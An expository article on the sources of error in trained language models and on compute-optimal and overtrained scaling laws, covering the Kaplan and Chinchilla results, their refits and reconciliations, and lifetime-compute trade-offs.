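# Which source of error dominates in compute-optimal and overtrained language models

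## What are the sources of error in a trained language model, and what is approximate realizability?

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the first stage, a developer runs a large amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. A second stage, reinforcement learning, turns the pretrained model into an assistant that can write code or answer questions.

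A trained language model still predicts text worse than an ideal predictor would. The network may have too few parameters to represent the ideal predictor (approximation error), or it may have seen too little text to determine the right parameters (estimation error). Training may also have failed to find the best parameters for the text it had (optimization error). Learning theorists add these three errors to get the total gap between the model and the ideal predictor.

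### Loss and the entropy of text

The loss on a single token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. A model's loss is the average over text that it did not train on, measured in nats per token. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Some developers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and carries the same information. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a token of probability p needs a code of length −log p. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, uses both equivalences to propose perplexity as a measure that laboratories could share. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend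 on the later reinforcement-learning stage, so it measures the raw predictor alone.

No predictor can reach zero loss, because a text does not fully determine its own continuation. Suppose that after a certain context the next token is A half of the time, and B or C a quarter of the time each. The best forecast gives exactly those probabilities, and its average loss is still 1.040 nats. The predictor that gives the true probabilities after every context is the Bayes predictor, and its average loss is the entropy of the text. A model that assigns equal probability to A, B and C in this example has an average loss of log 3, or 1.099 nats. The difference of 0.059 nats is its excess loss.

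In general, write h for the context, t for the next token, p\* for the true distribution and p for the model's. The expected loss R(p) then splits in two:

$$R(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p^*(t \mid h)\right] + \mathbb{E}_h\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^*(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h)\right)$$

Adding and subtracting log p\*(t | h) inside the average splits it into two terms. The first is the entropy, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p\*/p) under the true distribution, over all contexts. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the true distribution on every context that occurs. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the mathematical theory, uses this identity to extend the standard error analysis to language models.

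The first term is awkward in practice because nobody knows the entropy of English, and a model's loss is only an upper bound on it. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a measured loss of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is roughly one bit per character, close to what the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated for printed English by having people guess the next letter. Shannon took his results to mean that the entropy per character levels off once the reader has seen about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four models of between one and eight billion parameters. On ordinary web text, the average code length was still falling at a context of about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though poetry did seem to reach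 one. They say the curves are even consistent with an entropy that falls to zero at unlimited context, though the decay is very slow. The entropy of text therefore depends on the kind of text and on how much of it a predictor can see, which complicates reading the constant in a fitted scaling law as the entropy.

Differences in loss between models are easier to interpret, because the entropy of a fixed test set is the same for every model, so any fall in loss is a fall in excess loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures, which fall by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. The older models must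 therefore have had error at least as large as the total fall that better training or a better network could remove, but the curve doesn't show which kind of error it was.

### Hypothesis classes and realizability

The hypothesis class, F, of a network with a fixed architecture and size is the set of predictors it can produce across all possible settings of its weights. Training can only select one predictor from F.

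A learning problem is realizable if the true distribution is a member of F. The agnostic setting drops that assumption and compares the learner with the best member of F. For text, exact realizability is possible in theory but has no practical use. Jiao and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a one-layer transformer can reproduce the true next-token probabilities for every possible context if its width is on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power of the sequence length plus one. OLMo 2 1B, one of the models in the entropy study, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the formula gives a width more than 20,000 digits long. This width is sufficient, and a cleverer construction might need far less, but it amounts to a lookup table for all possible texts and does not apply to networks that anyone could build.

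The useful notion is a weaker one. A class is approximately realizable at tolerance ε if

$$\inf_{p \in F} R(p) - R(p^*) \le \epsilon$$

or in words, if some setting of the weights comes within ε nats per token of the ideal predictor (or as near to that as one likes). The definition has an infimum in place of a minimum for a technical reason. A network class need not contain a best approximation to a given target at all, only an endless supply of better ones, as Petersen and Zech (2025), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, explain.

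Approximate realizability is informative only for a stated ε. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in OLMo's vocabulary has a loss of 11.5 nats per token, so any class that includes it is approximately realizable at ε = 11.5. Even a small ε per token adds up over a document, since 0.05 nats per token is 50 nats over a thousand tokens. If a trained model has excess loss δ, its class is approximately realizable at ε = δ. The class may still contain a much better model, so a high δ doesn't imply that the class is poor.

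### Three gaps that add up

The standard accounting comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. It needs four predictors: the ideal one, f\*; the best member of the class, f_F; the member that best fits a training sample of n examples, f_n; and the member that the optimizer actually returned, written with a tilde because it is only an approximation to f_n. The excess loss of the last is then a sum of three differences:

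$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so this identity holds for any learner. Bottou and Bousquet average each difference over random draws of the training sample. The approximation error depends only on the class and the true distribution, so neither more data nor more training changes it. Approximate realizability is defined by comparing this error with ε.

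The first two differences are never negative, but the third can be on a particular sample. The optimizer reduces the training loss, while the formula uses loss on the whole distribution, and stopping early sometimes gives a lower loss on that distribution than minimizing the training loss exactly.

Bottou and Bousquet call a case realizable when the fitted function has zero loss on every training example. That usage is natural when each input has one right answer. For text, however, a model that matched the true distribution perfectly would still have a loss equal to the distribution's entropy.

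### A line fitted to a curve

A small regression problem, with squared error in place of log loss, illustrates all three gaps. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let y equal x + x² plus noise that is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. The ideal predictor is the curve x + x². Its expected squared error is 0.04, which comes from the noise and corresponds to the entropy. The hypothesis class is the set of straight lines a + bx.

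The best line is 1/3 + x. It misses the variation of x² around its mean, so the approximation error is the variance of x², which is 4/45, or about 0.089.

For four training examples at x = −0.8, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, with observed values of 0.04, −0.36, 0.04 and 1.24, the least-squares line is 0.240 + 0.765x. Any line a + bx is worse than the best one by (a − 1/3)² + (b − 1)²/3, so this line's estimation error is 0.027.

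Last, suppose that instead of solving for the least-squares line directly, the optimizer starts from a = b = 0 and takes three steps of gradient descent on the average squared error, with step size 0.5. The intercept reaches 0.240 at the first step, but the slope rises slowly, from 0.260 after the first step to 0.432 after the second and 0.545 after the third. The resulting line has 0.051 more expected error than the least-squares line, and this difference is the optimization error. The total excess error is 0.167, a little over half of which comes from restricting the model to lines.

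Quadratics contain the true curve, so the problem is realizable for them and their approximation error is zero. But a quadratic has three parameters to the line's two, and each step of gradient descent has to update every parameter using every example, so each step takes more compute. If we measure the compute of a run as examples times parameters times steps, the line used 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 units. The table compares four classes, each trained on the same four examples with at most 24 units.

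| Class | Parameters | Steps | Approximation | Estimation | Optimization | Total excess | Total excess with unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1 | 6 | 0.422 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Lines | 2 | 3 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.051 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| Quadratics | 3 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.158 | 0.039 |
| Cubics | 4 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.198 | 0.042 |

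(Rounding puts some totals off by one in the last place.)

Moving from lines to quadratics removes 0.089 of approximation error but adds nearly as much other error, mostly optimization error, because only two steps fit the budget. Cubics do worse than lines. With unlimited steps, quadratics easily do best, and their only remaining error is estimation error. The largest error in a quadratic model therefore changes from optimization error to estimation error when the step limit is removed, although the class, the curve and the examples stay the same.

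In the cubic row, the curve fitted with unlimited steps passes exactly through all four points, including their noise, so its training error is zero, but its excess error is larger than the quadratic's. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) describes the extreme case, a function that has no training error because it memorizes the label of every example it has seen, but has no guarantee of accuracy on new inputs because it answers them arbitrarily.

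### Examples or computing time

The two "total" columns correspond to Bottou and Bousquet's distinction between small-scale and large-scale learning problems. In both, the learner chooses the class, the number of examples and the accuracy of the optimization, subject to limits on available examples and computing time. In a small-scale problem, the examples run out first. The learner then has enough time to reduce the optimization error to zero, and only the old trade-off remains, in which a larger class lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. A problem is large-scale if time runs out first, regardless of the absolute size of the data. More examples still lower the estimation error, but they make each pass over the data slower, and a more exact optimum takes time that could have gone to more examples or a larger class.

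A less accurate optimizer can therefore learn better, which surprised people used to small problems. Ordinary gradient descent uses all n examples for each step. Stochastic gradient descent uses one example picked at random, so its steps take little computation but are noisy, and it needs many more of them to reach a given training accuracy. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, the time stochastic gradient descent needs to bring the excess error within ε of its floor grows like 1/ε. For ordinary gradient descent, it can grow as fast as 1/ε², with additional logarithmic factors, when the estimation error shrinks slowly with data. The result applies to models that are linear in their parameters, with convex losses, and takes the hypothesis class as given. Bottou and Bousquet did not analyse the approximation error because they thought choosing a class raised too many practical questions to treat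 in general. A developer makes this choice when deciding how many parameters a language model should have.

### What theory can say about real networks

The three-way split remains the standard frame. Petersen and Zech organise their textbook around it, and the 2026 review uses it too, but with two terms defined differently. In the review, Jiao and colleagues measure optimization error on the training sample and replace estimation error with the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over the entire class. The terms then add up to an upper bound on the excess rather than the excess itself. In the toy problem, the line after three steps has an optimization error of 0.016 by this definition and 0.051 by the older one. Claims about which error "dominates" can therefore depend on the definition used.

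Most of the results in the review assume that the optimizer finds the exact best fit, which sets the training error to zero. Some guarantees do cover all three errors, mainly for regression and certain differential equations, but they rely on specially structured networks and a training method that keeps the weights within fixed limits. Jiao and colleagues list attention-based networks, which include transformers, and Adam, a widely used adaptive optimizer, among the cases still to be worked out. Their own analysis of language models takes the training error as given, and nobody has estimated it. Classical bounds on estimation error also grow with the number of parameters per training example, and Petersen and Zech note that they give no useful guarantee for networks with more parameters than examples.

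The errors are also hard to measure in a trained model, because the formula refers to f_n, the exact best fit to the training data. A few lines of algebra gave f_n in the toy problem, but nobody can compute it for a deep network, since the training loss is not convex in the weights and finding its global minimum is intractable, as Bottou and colleagues say. For a language model that passes over its text only once, it is difficult even to say where estimation error stops and optimization error starts. The theory therefore defines the types of error, but their sizes have to be found by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measuring how the loss changes.

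The question for such experiments is which of the three errors is largest in the language models that people train and use. The answer matters to developers because each error has a different remedy (more parameters for approximation error, more text for estimation error, better training for optimization error), and money spent on the wrong one is largely wasted. It matters to theory because only approximation error bears directly on realizability. If most of a model's excess loss is approximation error, even the best predictor in its class has most of that excess, and more text or training at that size can't remove it. If most of it is estimation or optimization error, the class contains a much better predictor than the one training found, and approximate realizability may hold at a far smaller ε than the trained model's loss would suggest.

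## How should a fixed training budget be divided between model size and data?

Training a dense transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations. Each token requires about 2N operations to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition per parameter) and about 4N to work out how each parameter should change. With C fixed, doubling the model size means halving the amount of text. A larger model has less approximation error and more text reduces estimation error, so the loss reaches a minimum at some intermediate model size. Two groups of researchers looked for that minimum, in 2020 and 2022, and gave very different advice.

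### The advice of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Each tenfold increase in one of these multiplies the loss by a constant factor, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model roughly 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

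Developers built models accordingly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends would eventually break down, because their rule adds data so slowly that the predicted loss falls below the lowest loss their own law for data allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^12 parameters and 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's training budget was 5.76 × 10^23 operations, so developers were already using the rule close to the scale where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

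### Three estimates from more than 400 models

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways.

In one method, the team trained each model size four times, with training lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its parameter count and number of training tokens. Lines fitted to these points on logarithmic axes gave an exponent of 0.50 for the growth of both parameters and tokens with compute.

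Another method fixed the compute in advance. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, they trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotting final loss against model size for each budget gives a valley-shaped curve, called an isoFLOP curve. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, and the nine lowest points gave exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data.

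For the remaining estimate, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data. All three sets of exponents are close to one half, so ten times the compute should go to a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as many tokens.

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods estimated that the best model would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and over four times its training data, and used about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

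The comparison was not fully controlled. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a higher-precision copy of its weights. Because it was trained on four times as much text, its training data was also more likely to include some of the test material. This was the only such comparison at large scale. A cleaner test at 10^21 operations compared two models of the same shape, each close to the size one of the groups recommended. The smaller model (2.8 billion parameters against 4.7 billion) finished with the lower loss.

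### The parametric law

The formula in the third estimate has become the standard description of how loss depends on scale:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the loss formula's shape from a version of the error decomposition in the previous section. They read E as the entropy of text (a reading that needs care) and A/N^α as the approximation error of transformers with N parameters. B/D^β covers the remaining error, which arises because training takes a finite number of steps in a single pass over a finite sample.

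The data term combines estimation error with optimization error. In a single pass over the data, more tokens also mean more optimization steps, so varying only N and D can't separate the two. The parameter term also depends on the training recipe. It measures how far the loss of models of size N remains above E as D grows under one particular recipe, so any flaw in the recipe that more data doesn't fix would show up in this term or in E.

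### Deriving the optimum

To find the best allocation, substitute D = C/(6N) into the law, which leaves N as the only variable:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B \left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The second term falls as N grows and the third rises. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

$$-\alpha A N^{-\alpha - 1} + \beta B \left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta - 1} = 0$$

Multiplying by N and putting D back gives the condition for a compute-optimal model:

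$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{A/N^{\alpha}}{B/D^{\beta}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Adding 1% to the parameters lowers the loss by about α% of the parameter term, and giving up 1% of the tokens to pay for them raises it by about β% of the data term. At the optimum these cancel. Solving for N gives the growth rates:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{C}{6 N_{\text{opt}}}$$

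If the two exponents are equal, the N and D of a compute-optimal model both grow as the square root of C. The parameter and data terms are then the same size at every budget, so neither error dominates.

This balance depends on α and β being close, which is an empirical finding and not a consequence of optimizing. If β were ten times α, the best model would have a parameter term ten times its data term. Kaplan and colleagues found an optimum like this using a law in model size and training steps, with exponents of 0.077 and 0.76. But their law has no constant E, so its size term includes the entropy of text as well as the approximation error, and the ten-to-one ratio is weak evidence about the relative sizes of the errors.

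### What was wrong with the original fit

Hoffmann and colleagues reported a floor of E = 1.69, a parameter term with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, and a data term with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they recovered 245 runs from a published scatter plot, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss, to a precision of about 0.01, from the point's colour. They excluded five outliers with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter and fitted the formula to the other 240 runs. Their fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

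The original constants fitted the recovered data poorly, for two reasons. The published β had been rounded from 0.2849, and rounding alone inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that it stopped before the fit was finished. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the confidence interval for the parameter exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

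According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the correction lowers the recommended amount of data from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, the ratio the original team had used to train Chinchilla. Under the refitted law, the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.51, which agrees with the estimates from training curves and isoFLOP valleys.

Which error appears larger in a given model also depends on the choice of constants. The table applies both sets to the two DeepMind models, with the original exponents unrounded.

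| Model | Constants | Parameter term | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280B, 300B tokens) | Original | 0.053 | 0.221 |
| Gopher | Refitted | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla (70B, 1.4T tokens) | Original | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| Chinchilla | Refitted | 0.081 | 0.075 |

The data term dominates Gopher's error with either set of constants. For Chinchilla, the original constants make the data term 1.7 times the parameter term, while the refitted ones make them nearly equal. Given the refit's standard errors, β/α is 1.05, give or take about 0.08, so either term could be slightly larger at the optimum. B is uncertain by more than half its value, because changes in B and β can largely offset each other over the range of the data.

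### Why the two groups disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, and lowering it reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule of about 131 billion tokens for nearly all their runs. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the same model would have reached with a schedule that ended at that point, so short runs look worse than they are.

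Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting its set-up one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and data grow in equal proportion.

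| Set-up, with corrections accumulating | Exponent for parameters | Optimal tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the compute of the final layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

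The final layer converts the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It makes up a small part of a large model but most of a tiny one, so leaving it out understates the training compute of small models by up to 90%. The warmup in the 2020 experiments lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire optimal run for many small models, so these models had to be trained on extra tokens to complete it. The experiments also fixed the batch size, the number of tokens processed before each update, at about half a million, which left small models with only a few hundred updates.

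Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, a correction the 2022 team thought essential, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The last row of the table uses no decay and still reproduces the 2022 result. Decay does lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets, but it has little effect on which split between model size and data minimizes the loss.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 results to how parameters were counted. The 2020 study left out the embeddings, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In DeepMind's family of models, embeddings account for about half of all parameters when the rest of the network has ten million. Pearce and Song used the 2022 law to simulate training curves for models in the 2020 size range, and left the embeddings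 out of the count. They obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, although the 2022 law's exponent is about 0.5.

The two explanations overlap more than they conflict. The 2020 paper reported an exponent of 0.88 from its raw data and 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song explain the corrected exponent, while Porian and colleagues reproduce both.

Much of the disagreement therefore came from optimization error. Porian and colleagues found that the shorter warmup and the tuning each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. Poor training had raised the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which made the benefit of size look greater than it was.

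Using the wrong exponent wasted a lot of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares the two allocation rules at equal loss and estimates that the 2022 rule reduces compute by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The refitted law gives a lower estimate for Gopher, which used about twice the compute that its loss required.

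### How general is the ratio of 20?

The popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training-curve method gives nearly the same ratio from 400 million parameters up to ten trillion. The law gives a constant ratio only if α = β, and then D/N equals (B/A) raised to the power 1/α. The value of 20 therefore depends on fitted constants, which vary with the text, the tokenizer and the training recipe.

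Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how much errors in the original records affect the ratio. They found that the published parameter counts differ from those implied by the published layer sizes by up to 15.2%. Refitting the law with three different versions of the counts left the ratio near 20. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the ratio but keeps it constant across budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count is more harmful, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones and so makes the ratio change with compute. Leaving out the embeddings is the same kind of mistake. The study used no new training runs, so it supports the arithmetic behind the rule of 20 but can't show that the rule applies to other data or architectures.

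Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that the optimal split between model size and data doesn't carry over exactly from one training setup to another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on its own data, at budgets of up to 10^22 operations, and found the model size and number of tokens that gave the lowest loss at each budget. The optimal number of tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the training budget, slightly faster than the optimal number of parameters. Extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the trend gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters.

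Part of the difference from 20 may come from the larger budget. Hoffmann and colleagues saw their frontier bend at high compute and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models, which would mean the best ratio of tokens to parameters is higher than they estimated. In the refitted law, however, the ratio falls slightly as the budget grows, from 18 at Chinchilla's budget to between 16 and 17 at Llama's. Other teams have found different ratios at ordinary budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which higher-quality data required fewer tokens per parameter, and Porian and colleagues cite a team that found much higher ratios.

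The ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so text that provides 20 tokens per parameter with the older tokenizer provides only about 16 with the newer one. A ratio of 20 is best treated as the right order of magnitude for a dense model, and developers who want an estimate accurate to better than a factor of two have to run experiments on their own data.

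### Can small experiments predict large models?

Such experiments are useful only if their results extrapolate. Meta's prediction covered a 3,800-fold range of compute, and most academic studies start from much smaller models.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. The result depended most on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 configurations per scale no law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. A recognizable law appeared at 64 and an accurate one at 256. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Once tuning was thorough, six different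 ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, so the counting problem that misled earlier work mattered less. Lourie and colleagues still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and they recommend small experiments mainly for qualitative conclusions.

The choice of runs matters as well. Many teams train all their models at the same number of tokens per parameter and fit the law to the results. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this fails. If D = kN in every run and the exponents are equal, the law reduces to

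$$L = E + \left(A + B k^{-\alpha}\right) N^{-\alpha}$$

and the data determine only the sum in brackets. Take k = 20 and α = β = 0.35. The constants A = 400 and B = 1,000 give a sum of about 750, and so do A = 700 and B = 144. Both pairs predict the same loss for every model with 20 tokens per parameter. With the first pair the two errors are about equal, and with the second the parameter term is 14 times the data term. When the exponents are close but unequal, the data can separate the terms in principle, but a little noise is enough to swamp the difference.

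In experiments with about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters, fits to runs with freely varied ratios predicted held-out losses better than fits to runs at fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. Kricheli and colleagues also derived a test for whether a set of ratios is varied enough, and 13 of 24 published designs failed it. The 2022 DeepMind runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, pass easily. A claim about which error dominates therefore needs a fit to runs at widely different ratios, and the DeepMind data and its refit remain a reasonable basis for such a claim.

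The additive form of the law is only an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) uses a public grid of training runs to compare it with a law in which N and D interact. The additive law's error was about three times as large for models larger than those in the fit (1.48 against 0.47), and about twice as large for longer training (1.98 against 0.88). At the farthest extrapolation, the two errors were nearly equal (2.46 against 2.32). But when the fit used only an L-shaped subset of the grid, the additive law's error at that extrapolation was much larger (9.82 against 1.57).

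If the effects of model size N and token count D interact, the loss no longer splits into a parameter term and a data term. A weaker form of the optimum condition still holds if the loss is smooth and the compute budget is proportional to ND. At the best allocation, adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss by as much as adding 1% more tokens. "Balanced" then describes the returns from increasing N or D, and the sizes of the two errors depend more on the formula used for the loss.

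### How much does a wrong allocation cost?

Near the optimum a wrong allocation costs little, because the gain in one term almost cancels the loss in the other. For a model whose size is x times the optimal one, at the same compute, the extra loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,(\alpha + \beta)\,\frac{A}{N_{\text{opt}}^{\alpha}}\,(\ln x)^2$$

The table applies the full refitted law to Chinchilla's budget, for which the best model has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. The last column compares each run's compute with the least compute needed to reach the same loss.

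| Size relative to optimum | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Extra loss | Compute relative to cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 294 | 0.130 | 0.046 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 1/2 | 74 | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.005 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.005 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.127 | 0.020 | 1.9 |

Halving or doubling the model from its optimal size raises the loss by 0.005 nats per token. Later work disagrees with Kaplan and colleagues about where the optimum lies, but they found the loss about equally flat around it. Models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

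In absolute terms the valley becomes flatter as budgets grow, because the whole reducible loss shrinks. On the refitted law, halving the model costs 0.034 nats at 10^19 operations and 0.002 at Llama 3's budget. Meta saw the same flattening in its isoFLOP curves and concluded that the exact size of its largest model mattered little. The refitted law would have given that budget a model of about 620 billion parameters, half as large again as the one Meta chose, yet it puts the difference in loss at only about 0.001 nats. (The refit describes other data and another tokenizer, so the comparison is rough.)

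The fraction of compute wasted by choosing the wrong model size does not shrink as the budget grows. Reducible loss falls only as C^-0.18 along the optimal path, where C is compute, so even a small difference in loss takes a lot of compute to recover. Training a model of half the optimal size wastes the same 18% of compute at every budget.

Because the loss is nearly flat around the optimal model size, the balance between the errors can shift considerably with little change in loss. At half the optimal size, the parameter term is 1.7 times the data term, and at a quarter it is 2.8 times. Halving the model size therefore turns a balanced model into a clearly parameter-limited one, but it raises the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat and halves the cost of running the model.

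## Why are small models trained far longer than is compute-optimal?

The compute-optimal rule accounts only for training compute. A developer also has to run the finished model, which takes about 2N floating-point operations per token for a model with N parameters, a third of what a training token takes. This figure doesn't depend on how long the model was trained, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes the same compute per token whether it was trained on one trillion tokens or fifteen trillion. The extra training happens once, while a smaller model saves compute on every token it processes, so a developer who expects enough use can reduce total compute by training a smaller model for longer.

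### Minimizing compute over a model's lifetime

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, reversed the problem. They fixed the loss at some value ℓ and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its lifetime:

$$\min_{N,\,D_{\text{train}}} \; 6N D_{\text{train}} + 2N D_{\text{inf}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(N, D_{\text{train}}) = \ell$$

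Here D_inf is the total number of tokens in all the requests the model will ever handle, including both prompts and answers. With the usual law for L, a Lagrange multiplier λ gives two conditions, one for each variable:

$$6D_{\text{train}} + 2D_{\text{inf}} = \lambda\,\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1}, \qquad 6N = \lambda\,\beta B D_{\text{train}}^{-\beta-1}$$

Dividing the first by the second removes λ, and multiplying both sides by N/D_train gives

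$$\frac{A/N^{\alpha}}{B/D_{\text{train}}^{\beta}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{D_{\text{inf}}}{3D_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

If the model will never be served, this is the compute-optimal condition from the previous section, and the two terms are about equal. If the model will serve three times as many tokens as it trained on, its parameter term should be about twice its data term. The more use a developer expects, the more parameter-limited the model that minimizes total compute is. The condition has no general closed-form solution for N and D_train, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

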